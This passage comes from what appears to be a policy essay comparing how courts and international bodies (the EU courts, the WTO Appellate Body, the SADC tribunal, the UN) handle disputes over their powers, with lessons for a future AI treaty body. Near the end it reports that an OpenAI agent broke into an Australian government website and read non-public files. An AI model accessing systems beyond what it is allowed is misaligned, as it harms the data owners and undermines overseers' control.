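The practical dispute was quite easy to settle. The judges had not found that the ECB was illegally financing governments, and Noerr's *Staatsanleihenkaufprogramm PSPP der Europäischen Zentralbank* explains that they would accept a new ECB decision showing that the programme was proportionate. Without one, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part after three months. The ECB supplied documents on its reasoning, the Bundestag declared itself satisfied in July 2020, and the purchases continued.

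The dispute over authority was harder to resolve. On 8 May the European Court responded that it alone could declare that an EU institution had broken EU law. Two days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the court always had "the final word on EU law" (European Sources Online, *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*). The Commission opened an infringement case against Germany in June 2021 (Euronews, *Brussels begins legal action against Germany over controversial ECB ruling*, 2021) and closed it on 2 December without going to court (Giegerich, *All’s well that ends well?*, 2021).

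The Commission gave three reasons, all commitments by the German government. IEU Monitoring's *Primacy of EU law* reports that Germany formally recognised the autonomy, primacy and uniform application of EU law. Germany also accepted the authority of the European Court and promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid another ultra vires finding. EU Law Live's *PSPP* reports "very strong commitments". But a government cannot give orders to an independent court, and the German judges did not withdraw their earlier finding. The settlement avoided a conflict that would have forced Germany to choose between its constitution and the EU treaties, and it left both courts' claims intact.

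### Two courts with the last word

Both courts have a coherent argument. The EU's powers come from its treaties, which give the European Court the job of interpreting them. If 27 national courts could each decide where those powers end, a law might be valid in Spain and void in Austria. The German court argues that Germany conferred powers on the EU through a German statute, and that German judges decide what that statute permits. No higher court can choose between these arguments. The European Court took a position similar to the German court's in *Kadi* (2008), when it refused to exempt UN sanctions from its own review of fundamental rights.

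Poland's Constitutional Tribunal took the German argument further by challenging the treaties themselves, whereas the German ruling of 2020 had rejected one judgment about one programme. From 2015 Poland's governing party, Law and Justice, had brought much of the judiciary under political influence, and the European Court had ordered changes. The tribunal rejected the European Court's interim orders on Polish courts on 14 July 2021. On 7 October, in response to a request from the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, it declared several treaty articles, as the European Court had interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. One was Article 1, which contains the phrase "ever closer union". The tribunal objected to a new stage of integration in which EU bodies acted outside the powers that Poland had given them. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* calls the October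 ruling an unprecedented attack on the EU's core principles.

On 18 December 2025 the European Court answered that national courts "cannot unilaterally determine the scope and limits" of the EU's powers, according to its press release, *Rule of law* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). A national court with doubts can only refer a question to the European Court, even when it doubts that court's own interpretation. The judges also held that Poland could not use its constitutional identity to escape values such as the rule of law, which it had accepted when it joined. They added that the tribunal was not an independent court, because in December 2015 parliament had elected three of its judges to seats that the previous parliament had already filled, and there were serious irregularities in the appointment of its president a year later.

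Critics saw this as another example of the European Court enlarging its own powers. A former Law and Justice prime minister called it a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). Brussels Signal's opinion article *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) argues that Poland never transferred authority over the structure of its judiciary. The critics have a point, because Article 19 of the EU treaty requires states to provide effective legal protection, and the Court developed detailed rules on the appointment of judges from that short sentence. But the Court's reading is easier to defend than they suggest, because the right to go to court means little if the government controls the judge.

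The judgment may have little practical effect on the dispute over primacy. The government that took office in December 2023 had already withdrawn Poland's defence. The legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski writes in *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that nobody in Poland or the EU takes the tribunal seriously any more. Changing the tribunal is difficult, because the president, who is close to Law and Justice, can veto the necessary laws. The Commission could eventually ask for a fine (Wahl, 2026, *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*), but this would punish a government that wants to comply.

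Germany's constitutional court is independent, so the finding about Polish appointments does not affect it, but the rest of the judgment does. Wahl reads the judgment as a rule for all national constitutional courts, which would mean that the German court had no right to do what it did in 2020. The German court has never accepted that it lacks this right.

### A separate court for disputes over powers

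Several lawyers have suggested giving these disputes to a body other than the European Court or a national court. In the 1990s the legal scholar Joseph Weiler proposed a Constitutional Council, chaired by the European Court's president and made up of members from national constitutional courts. It would have checked whether the EU had the power to adopt a new law before the law took effect. National judges would probably have found it harder to reject a decision that their colleagues had helped to make. But the council would have examined only new laws, so it could not have reviewed court judgments such as *Van Gend en Loos*.

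Roman Herzog, a former president of both Germany and its constitutional court, went further in 2008. Angered by *Mangold*, he and Lüder Gerken called for a court, independent of the European Court, to rule on the limits of the EU's powers. After the bond-buying ruling, Weiler and Daniel Sarmiento suggested a more modest change, a new chamber within the European Court to hear appeals on the EU's powers. The Court's own judges would sit on it with judges from national constitutional courts.

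Governments have adopted none of these proposals. When they revised the treaties in the 2000s, they chose a political check instead. National parliaments can object that a draft law breaches subsidiarity because member states could do the job themselves. If objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the Commission must reconsider the draft but can keep it. The check applies only to legislation and only to objections about subsidiarity.

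The main obstacle to a new court is that it would probably need a treaty amendment, which every member would have to ratify. Governments that benefit from uniform rules have little reason to create a court whose main purpose is to strike down some of those rules. It would also be hard to decide which cases the court should hear. *Van Gend en Loos* seemed to concern a single article on customs duties, and its importance for the EEC's powers became clear only with the ruling. A court of competence would also have to rule on the extent of its own jurisdiction, so critics could accuse it of exceeding its powers too.

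A mixed chamber would avoid some of these problems because national judges would share in the decision. The founders of an AI body could include one in the original treaty and so avoid a separate amendment. They would have to decide whether a disputed order stays in force while the chamber considers it. If an order to stop training stayed in force, a company might lose months of work to an unlawful decision, but if the appeal suspended the order, the company could finish training the model before the judges ruled.

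## The WTO Appellate Body: a court its members stopped

The United States refused to agree to new judges for the WTO's Appellate Body, the highest court for trade disputes, which has been unable to take new appeals since December 2019. American officials accused the Appellate Body of widening its own mandate, much as critics accuse the European Court. The German Constitutional Court did not go nearly as far when it rejected the European Court's bond-buying judgment in May 2020, and the European Court carried on hearing cases.

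### Rulings that no single state could stop

Under the trade system that preceded the WTO, a government that lost a case could block the ruling against it. The WTO's founders ended this in 1995. A panel, usually of three people, now hears a dispute first, and either side can appeal on points of law. Three of the Appellate Body's seven members hear each appeal. They can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal conclusions, as the WTO's *Appellate Body* explains. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which every WTO member has a seat, then adopts the ruling unless all members present agree to reject it. Adoption is practically automatic because the winner would have to agree to the rejection.

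Appointments follow the opposite rule. Appellate Body members serve four years, renewable once, and the Dispute Settlement Body must choose them by consensus.

| Decision | What it needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a panel | A second request | Only all members together |
| Adopt a ruling | No consensus against it | Only all members together |
| Appoint an appeal judge | Consensus | Any one member |
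| Adopt an official interpretation of a WTO agreement | Three-quarters of all members | Any 42 of the 166 members |
| Amend the dispute rules | Consensus | Any one member |

A government that thought the judges had misread an agreement therefore had few ways to correct them. It could ask for an official interpretation, but members had never adopted one by the time appeals stopped. The United States had little hope of getting 125 votes, because many other members benefited from the rulings it disliked. Jennifer Hillman, a former Appellate Body member, told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the strong dispute system had contributed to an imbalance in the WTO, whose other functions were much weaker.

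### The American charges

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) set out its case against the Appellate Body in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), two months after appeals had stopped. USTR's main argument relies on Article 3.2 of the dispute rules, under which rulings "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations. USTR argues that the judges did both by filling gaps that negotiators had left.

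One example is the dispute over WTO rules that restrict subsidies from "a government or any public body". USTR thinks "public body" covers any entity that a government controls, including Chinese state-owned companies. The Appellate Body required the entity to possess or exercise governmental authority, which is harder to prove. Its defenders can reply that the treaty pairs the phrase with "government", and that judges are also supposed to clarify the agreements under Article 3.2. Article 3.2 cannot settle such an argument, because a ruling adds to an obligation only if the judges have misread it, and the Appellate Body made the final decision on whether they had.

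The charge about delay is simpler. Article 17.5 generally allows 60 days for an appeal and "in no case" more than 90. USTR accepts that the Appellate Body generally kept to the limit before 2011, but complains that it then routinely missed the deadline without consulting the parties, and that some appeals took over a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists a lack of resources among the points made in the body's defence. This explains the delays but does not make them lawful. But the United States made the shortage worse from 2017 by blocking new judges, and the rules do not cancel a late ruling. Cancelling it would punish the winner for the court's slowness.

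USTR also objects that the Appellate Body turned its own reports into binding precedent. In 2008, after a panel had declined to follow earlier Appellate Body rulings, the Appellate Body held that panels should depart from them only for "cogent reasons". That phrase is not in the WTO agreements, which reserve official interpretations for the members. But under Article 3.2, the dispute system should also provide "security and predictability", and traders would have little of either if each panel could interpret the same sentence differently. Although the test allowed some departures, a mistaken interpretation could still bind governments that had taken no part in the original case and had almost no chance of overturning it by vote.

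Another complaint is that judges finished appeals after their terms had ended. USTR argues that only members can extend a term, and points out that these judges had a financial interest in slow cases because they kept receiving fees. To allow this, the Appellate Body relied on a procedural rule it had written in 1996. Many international courts have a similar rule, since replacing a judge halfway through a case wastes time, but their founding treaties often provide for it.

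In its report, USTR calculates that the WTO has found an American measure unlawful between five and six times a year. This figure should be treated with some caution because it seems to apply a loss rate of 90% to all 155 complaints against the United States over 25 years, although many complaints end without a ruling. According to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the United States has also filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, and complainants usually win the cases that reach a ruling. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) calls the report "sophomoric" and treats it as a defence of protectionism. That may be a fair account of the motive, but it does not answer the report's charges about the text.

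### Zeroing

The charge with the most money at stake concerns dumping, or selling a product abroad for less than at home. If dumping harms its industry, an importing country can impose a duty to offset the price difference. Suppose a Korean company sells washing machines for $100 at home and exports three to the United States, at $80, $100 and $120. The average export price is $100, so there is no dumping on average. Under zeroing, American officials would count the $20 shortfall on the first machine but treat the $20 excess on the third as zero. They would find $20 of dumping on $300 of exports, a margin of 6.7%.

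The Appellate Body first ruled against zeroing in 2001, in a case India brought against the European Community, and later applied the same reasoning to the United States. USTR replies that nothing in the Anti-Dumping Agreement prohibits the method, and that the judges kept changing their reasons. It adds that the agreement allows for provisions with more than one permissible interpretation, and that judges should then accept a government's reading even if they prefer another.

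The Appellate Body had a good answer for the usual method of calculation. The agreement requires officials to compare the average home price with the average price of "all comparable export transactions", and a $120 sale that officials treat as a $100 sale is not fully included in that average.

The American argument is stronger under one exception in the agreement. This exception lets officials compare the average home price with individual export prices if an exporter charges much less to particular customers or regions, or at particular times. Without zeroing, the three differences in the example are $20, $0 and minus $20, which again add up to zero. The exception would then always give the same result as the usual method and serve no purpose. In 2016 the Appellate Body rejected zeroing under the exception too, and avoided this problem by limiting the exception to the unusually cheap sales.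 A 2019 panel refused to follow that ruling. Since experienced trade adjudicators disagreed, the American reading seems at least permissible.

### How the appeals stopped

In 2016 the Obama administration opposed a second term for the Korean judge Seung Wha Chang, citing rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked all appointments to the Appellate Body. According to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020), two more terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving only one of the three judges needed to hear an appeal. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

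In late 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a compromise decision for the WTO's General Council that covered most of the United States' procedural complaints. It would have restored the 90-day limit unless the parties agreed to extend it, restricted the work of departing judges, and stated that rulings did not create binding precedent. The United States rejected it, arguing that members first had to understand why the judges had ignored the existing rules. The concern was reasonable because the draft mostly repeated rules that the Appellate Body had already broken. But the United States offered no text of its own that would have ended the block.

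The dispute rules prevent members from adopting a panel report while an appeal is under way. Without a court to hear the appeal, the loser can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States has also done so, including over its steel and aluminium tariffs. In September 2026 the head of the WTO's legal division counted 25 of these appeals "into the void", the Mail & Guardian reports.

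The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the dispute system has stopped working, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). She has some evidence. In the two years to March 2026, governments brought 22 new disputes, accepted panel reports in five without an appeal and settled eight others, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. But a government that expects to lose can now negotiate knowing that it can escape the ruling. Brazil faces this problem in challenging American duties of up to 37.5% on its exports. The United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel on 24 November 2026, but a defendant can do so only once, so Brazil can get its panel on 17 December, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil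 contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026). If Brazil then wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

### The replacement and the reform talks

In 2020 a group of WTO members, including the European Union, China and Brazil, created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promised to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, whose awards bind the parties. The MPIA reached 62 members with 60.4% of world trade when Cambodia joined in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. That total counts the EU and each of its 27 member states separately. The total is 35 if they are counted as one member, as in the list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026).

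By March 2026 the MPIA had decided only two appeals, though Okonjo-Iweala argues that its main benefit is the promise not to appeal into the void. Its members also addressed one of the American complaints by giving arbitrators 90 days to rule, letting them streamline a case to meet the deadline, and requiring the parties' agreement for any extension. The arrangement does not cover disputes with the United States, India or Indonesia, which have not joined.

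In 2022 ministers promised a working dispute system by 2024. Members missed that deadline, and nobody has reported any substantive progress since December 2024, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). The ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on reform, and the next is due in 2028. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), members agreed in September that they needed to relearn the history of the dispute system. They have since held information sessions.

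On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing new judges. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States refused again, having identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. The United States would not let the court resume work while reform talks continued. Colombia replied that members have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise. The dispute rules impose that duty but also require consensus, so a single member can block the appointments.

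### A tribunal suspended in southern Africa

The Southern African Development Community (SADC) opened a tribunal in Windhoek in 2005. Its best-known case came from Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer whose land the government had taken without compensation. Zimbabwe had changed its constitution so that its own courts could not hear challenges to such seizures. In November 2008 the tribunal ruled for Campbell and dozens of other farmers. It found that Zimbabwe had denied them access to a court and, with one judge dissenting, that the seizures amounted to racial discrimination.

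Zimbabwe refused to comply and argued that the tribunal had no authority over it. The tribunal reported this to SADC's summit of national leaders, which could have acted against Zimbabwe. In August 2010 the summit instead ordered a review of the tribunal and stopped it from taking new cases. The review found that the tribunal had been lawfully established, but in May 2011 the leaders froze its pending cases and declined to reappoint or replace its judges. A protocol they adopted in 2014 would limit a new tribunal to disputes between states, so a farmer like Campbell could not bring a case.

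The leaders could argue that the tribunal had exceeded its mandate, because SADC had no human rights treaty for it to apply and the judges relied largely on a clause committing members to the principles of "human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Governments could have defined those rights more narrowly for future cases, but instead they removed every individual's access to the tribunal, including people whose cases had nothing to do with land. In 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully in joining the suspension and signing the protocol. South Africa later withdrew its signature, but this did not reopen the tribunal.

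### A declaration to the Court of Human Rights

Governments have been more careful with the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights in the 46 Council of Europe states. In May 2025, nine of them, led by Italy and Denmark, published a letter calling for "a new and open-minded conversation" about how judges interpret the convention. They wanted more freedom to expel foreign nationals, especially those who had committed crimes. In December, 27 states signed a stricter statement, according to Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration*.

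All 46 then adopted the Chișinău Declaration on 15 May 2026. They emphasised the high threshold for inhuman or degrading treatment, which can prevent a deportation, and urged the court to concentrate on serious or widespread violations. They also asked the judges for guidance on difficult questions, such as when several poor conditions of detention together break the convention. The British government had promised "an updated interpretation" of the convention, but the declaration is not legally binding and, in strictly legal terms, "changes nothing" (Jha 2026, *Soft Words, Hard Borders*). The states also reaffirmed the court's independence and their duty to obey its judgments (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Council of Europe*).

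The declaration still puts pressure on the judges. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure* interprets it as encouraging them to follow the governments' views without imposing those views. The governments are the defendants in almost every case, and the migrants who sue them had no vote on the declaration. But the judges can resist more easily than Appellate Body members could. They serve a single nine-year term, so they don't have to seek reappointment, and they stay in office until they are replaced. A parliamentary assembly elects them by majority, so one government cannot empty the court.

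Governments have also changed the convention openly. After a 2012 conference in Brighton, they drafted a protocol adding to the convention's preamble the principles that states have the primary responsibility for protecting rights and that they have some discretion in doing so. The protocol took effect in 2021, once every member had ratified it, and the judges remained free to decide how the principles applied.

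### Correcting a court or disabling it

The difference is clearest for people who already have a case. A migrant who applied to the European Court of Human Rights the day after the Chișinău Declaration could still win. The farmers in southern Africa lost their court, and the EU won its nickel case but could not enforce the result. Governments that want a different rule can change it for later cases and still let the court decide pending ones.

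The number of governments behind a measure is a poorer guide. The United States acted against the wishes of 132 others and the SADC leaders acted together, but both left a court unable to work. When individuals sue governments, agreement among those governments may even be a reason for suspicion.

However, WTO members had so few ways to correct the Appellate Body that a government with a good complaint could easily conclude that only a blockade would get attention. The founders of an AI tribunal could let members change its interpretation of the treaty by the double majority already suggested for threshold changes. For example, if the tribunal ruled that a developer had broken the compute threshold by splitting one training run among four data centres, members who disagreed could adopt a different interpretation, but the judgment against that developer would stand. The tribunal would also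 need a rule that judges stay until their successors arrive, or one state could still close it by refusing to appoint anyone.

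## The United Nations: who decides whether an organ has exceeded its powers

No institution has final authority to interpret the UN Charter, as the Appellate Body had for the trade agreements until the United States blocked new judges. The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion when an authorised UN body asks for one, but otherwise each organ decides for itself what it may do. The Security Council has used this freedom most boldly, imposing permanent rules on every country and ordering governments to freeze the assets of people who had no chance to defend themselves.

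### Three opinions on unwritten powers

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from the state responsible, a power that the Charter does not mention. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the Court held that it could, because the UN has any power "essential to the performance of its duties", even if unwritten. The UN needed this power because it sends people on dangerous missions, and someone who had to rely on his own government for protection might not stay independent of it.

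The judges were unanimous about the UN's own losses but split eleven to four over whether it could also claim for the harm to the victim. One of the four, the American judge Green Hackworth, thought an implied power should follow from a power that the Charter expressly grants, not from the organisation's general duties. That difference could matter a lot for an AI treaty body with a duty to prevent dangerous training and an express power to inspect data centres. Under the majority's test, the body could claim the power to read researchers' emails if that was essential to its duty. Hackworth's test would allow this only if inspectors needed the emails to inspect a data centre.

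Israel, which faced the claim, had not yet joined the UN. The judges held that fifty states, the vast majority of the international community, could create an organisation that non-members also had to recognise. Israel paid about $54,600 in 1950. WAICO, with 38 founding states, could not rely on the same argument today.

The next dispute was over who had to pay for peacekeeping. The General Assembly had sent peacekeepers to Egypt in 1956, and the Security Council had sent a force to the Congo in 1960. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either operation, and France refused to pay for the second. One argument against paying was that the Charter left such operations and their financing to the Council alone. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice concluded by nine votes to five that the costs of both operations were expenses of the organisation,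 which all members had to share. It reasoned that only the Council can order coercive action, but that the peacekeepers were not there to coerce any state.

The opinion also made it harder to challenge an organ's authority. If the UN takes a step that seems appropriate for one of its stated purposes, the International Court of Justice presumes that the step is within the UN's powers. The judges recalled that the Charter's drafters had rejected proposals to give the court final authority to interpret it, so "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". Even if the wrong organ had acted, the UN might still have to pay, just as the owners of a block of flats may have to pay a builder whom their agent hired without permission.

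Judge Percy Spender voted with the majority but warned that majority rule could in practice let an organ act beyond its powers. The Soviet Union still did not pay after the opinion. By 1964 it owed so much that it should have lost its vote in the General Assembly, but the other members avoided almost all formal votes that session so that they would not have to decide whether to enforce the penalty. The United States stopped demanding enforcement in 1965.

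The third opinion went against the organisation. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether using nuclear weapons in war would be illegal, given the effects on health. It argued that doctors could do so little after a nuclear attack that prevention was the only real treatment, and that prevention required clarity about the law. The International Court of Justice (1996) refused to answer because the question did not arise within the scope of the WHO's activities. The vote was eleven to three (United Nations, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, 1996).

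The judges went through the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution. The organisation may deal with the effects of a nuclear attack, but it would have to treat the same burns whether or not the attack was legal. One function allows "all necessary action" to attain the WHO's objective, the highest possible level of health for everyone, but the judges found that even this did not cover the question of legality. They relied on the principle of speciality, a form of conferral that ties an organisation's powers to its purposes. On the same day, they answered a similar question about nuclear weapons from the General Assembly, whose mandate is much wider.

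The WHO opinion narrows the earlier two by requiring an implied power to be necessary for the particular job that states gave the body. The presumption of 1962 is also weaker for a specialised agency, because fewer acts fit its purposes. A majority vote does not make an act valid if it exceeds the body's powers, a principle Orakhelashvili uses against the OPCW's decision on Syria. A body created to police large training runs would have trouble justifying a ruling on whether AI-guided weapons are lawful, since the answer would not change how it counts FLOP. The founders of an AI body can limit its implied powers by giving it a narrow purpose. WAICO's purposes, which include dealing jointly with the risks of AI, leave much more room for implied powers.

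This protection has a serious weakness. The judges could rule on the WHO's powers only because the WHO had asked them a question. An AI body confident of its own authority would have no reason to ask, and one outside the UN system would not be able to. A single state cannot request an advisory opinion either, and would have to persuade a majority in the General Assembly to request one.

### Nine votes for 193 states

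The Security Council has five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can identify a threat to international peace, order sanctions and authorise force. Every UN member must comply. Such a decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of all five, but the Council has long held that an abstention does not block a decision, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so nine members can put a subject on the agenda against a permanent member's wishes.

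In the 1990s the Council set up war crimes tribunals, drew a border and administered territories. Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that these activities were still tied to particular conflicts and places. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, was not limited in this way. It requires all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by the time of the attacks. In 2004 resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups.

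Talmon (2005) records in *The Security Council as World Legislature* that Costa Rica's representative said the Council had "enacted legislation" for the first time in history. India objected that it could not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. Wang (2025) concludes in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* that the Council has not acquired a power to legislate, despite what these resolutions may suggest.

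Defenders of resolution 1373 reply that the Charter does not say a threat to peace must have a date or a location, and a terrorist network has neither. This is a good argument about what counts as a threat, but it is less convincing about the remedy. The Charter's examples of non-military measures, such as cutting trade or diplomatic relations, look like ways to put pressure on a culprit, not a permanent criminal code for everyone. Some lawyers add that governments cured any legal defect by complying, and every UN member did report to the committee that monitors the resolution. But a government may comply because it fears the permanent members, without agreeing that the Security Council had the power to make the rule.

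A resolution modelled on 1540 could require every state to register large chip clusters and ban private training runs above a compute threshold. It would take effect much sooner than any treaty, and only nine governments would have to vote for it. To give the Council an express power to legislate, members would have to amend the Charter, which needs 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members. The Council would find it hard to correct a mistake in such a resolution. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 have no expiry date, and any permanent member can veto their repeal, so an AI resolution should at least have a sunset clause.

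### The assets of Yassin Kadi

In October 2001 a Security Council committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit, added the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi to its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden. The United States had accused him of financing terrorism. All states then had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so by regulation within days. Kadi had no hearing and did not see the evidence against him.

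Kadi sued in the EU's courts and lost the first round in 2005. The lower court reasoned that obligations under the UN Charter prevail over other treaties, so it could test the Security Council's measures only against the most basic rules of international law. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned this ruling. It said it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the UN resolution, and that no treaty could exempt an EU law from fundamental rights. It found that the regulation had breached Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The judges accepted that a warning before the first freeze would have given him time to move his money, but held that he should have received the reasons afterwards. They left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

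The Commission sent Kadi a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, considered his comments and listed him again. He went back to court. In its final judgment, on 18 July 2013, the European Court held that evidence had to support at least one of the stated reasons. It found that one reason was too vague and that the authorities had produced no evidence for the others. The UN committee had removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, after his assets had been frozen for about eleven years, although no court had convicted him.

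European governments could no longer be sure of obeying both the Council and their own courts. This was probably the main reason the Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests from people on the list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took up the post in 2010.

| Period | How a request reached the committee | What it took to leave the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2006 | A government had to make it | All fifteen members agreed |
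| 2006 to 2009 | A UN office also forwarded requests from individuals | All fifteen members agreed |
| 2009 to 2011 | The Ombudsperson investigated and reported | All fifteen members agreed |
| Since 2011 | The Ombudsperson investigates and recommends | Nothing more, unless all fifteen members object within 60 days or one refers the case to the Council |

Prost could question governments, meet the person concerned and report their answers to the committee. The 2011 change gave her recommendations real force, and it works like the WTO's rule for adopting rulings. A member could still refer a case to the Council, where the veto applies. This could have made the reform worthless, but no member did so in the first ten years, and the reviews took more than fifty people off the list in that time.

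The Ombudsperson's office still falls well short of a court. It cannot compel a government to hand over intelligence, and it covers only the sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017, and a later holder, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021 over the office's lack of independence. In 2013 the European Court did not regard the procedure as effective judicial protection.

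An AI body could face the same problem if it barred a named company from buying chips or listed a researcher as working on forbidden methods. National authorities would have to carry out the order, and a European court would probably ask them for evidence. Because the draft superintelligence agreement keeps most details of model tests confidential, European governments might be unable to defend the orders they had promised to enforce. In urgent cases, the body may have to issue the order before giving reasons, because a developer with advance warning could copy its model abroad. The company or researcher should then get reasons and a prompt review. If the reviewer recommends lifting the restriction, it should end unless a large majority votes to keep it. The Council took almost ten years to reach a similar rule for its terrorism list.

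### Cholera in Haiti

Kadi could sue the EU, but people harmed directly by the UN usually have no one to sue, because a 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity. The immunity has a sensible purpose, which is to stop governments from using their own courts to harass the UN for criticising them.

In October 2010 sewage from a base of Nepalese UN peacekeepers contaminated a river in Haiti and started a cholera epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people and infected some 800,000. Lawyers for about 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation in November 2011. The convention that gives the UN immunity also obliges it to provide a way of settling private claims, and its agreement with Haiti promised a claims commission, but the UN had not set one up. In February 2013 it rejected the claims as "not receivable" because they would involve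 reviewing political and policy matters. The victims then sued in New York, where an appeal court upheld the UN's immunity in August 2016.

That December the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims. Contributions were voluntary, and governments paid only a small part of the total. The UN had in effect judged a claim against itself, and the victims had no way to appeal.

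An organisation that is immune from lawsuits can still break the law. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under these articles, an organisation must make reparation for its wrongful acts, and Article 8 covers acts by officials who exceeded their authority or ignored instructions. An AI body could therefore not escape responsibility by arguing that an inspector had acted beyond their powers. Under Article 61, a state can also be responsible if it uses an organisation to avoid its own obligations. But the articles are not a treaty, and they do not create a court where victims could bring claims.

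Suppose inspectors from an AI body order a data centre to shut down on mistaken evidence, and a hospital that depends on it loses its records. If the body has the same immunity as the UN, neither could sue it. The founding treaty could require the body to have insurance and a claims commission with independent members before inspections begin. The UN promised a commission for the Haitian victims but never set one up, so the treaty should also say that immunity does not apply to private claims until the commission is working.

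### The Security Council discusses AI

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). In September 2025 its members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national frameworks (CADE, *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). France convened another meeting on 23 September 2026, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

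Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). This may be the Council's most realistic task. Resolution 1540 already requires states to stop non-state groups from making such weapons by any method, so members would be extending a rule they have accepted for over twenty years.

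The United States opposed anything broader. Michael Kratsios said that dialogue in the Council must not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as wanting "this body and others like it" to share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was friendlier to international rules and called for better regulation and emergency response. But at another Council debate in November, he repeated Xi's warning about stretching the idea of national security. China could use the same argument against a binding resolution, since the Council must call something a threat to peace before acting under Chapter VII.

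*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that even Britain, which wanted a single set of global standards, planned to seek them through its 2027 G20 presidency. The Council's briefing would also be a poor basis for rules binding every country. The Council's mandate narrowed the discussion, and IPS Journal complains that the briefing left out AI's effects on jobs and inequality and that none of the invited speakers came from the Global South or civil society.

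A plan that relies on the Council to punish violations would work mainly against states that no permanent member would protect. The Council might impose sanctions on a small country that hid a data centre, but the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves or protect a partner, as Russia and China did with Iran. On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June and read non-public files. Nine members could put a complaint about such a break-in on the Council's agenda, but the United States could veto any binding order against OpenAI.

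Australia could act without the Council. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urges every country to close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements. No other government could veto that decision. But the pressure on a company would depend on how many large economies took part, as it would with the conditions on market access that Macron proposed.

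## Is a treaty mandate for gradual change legitimate?

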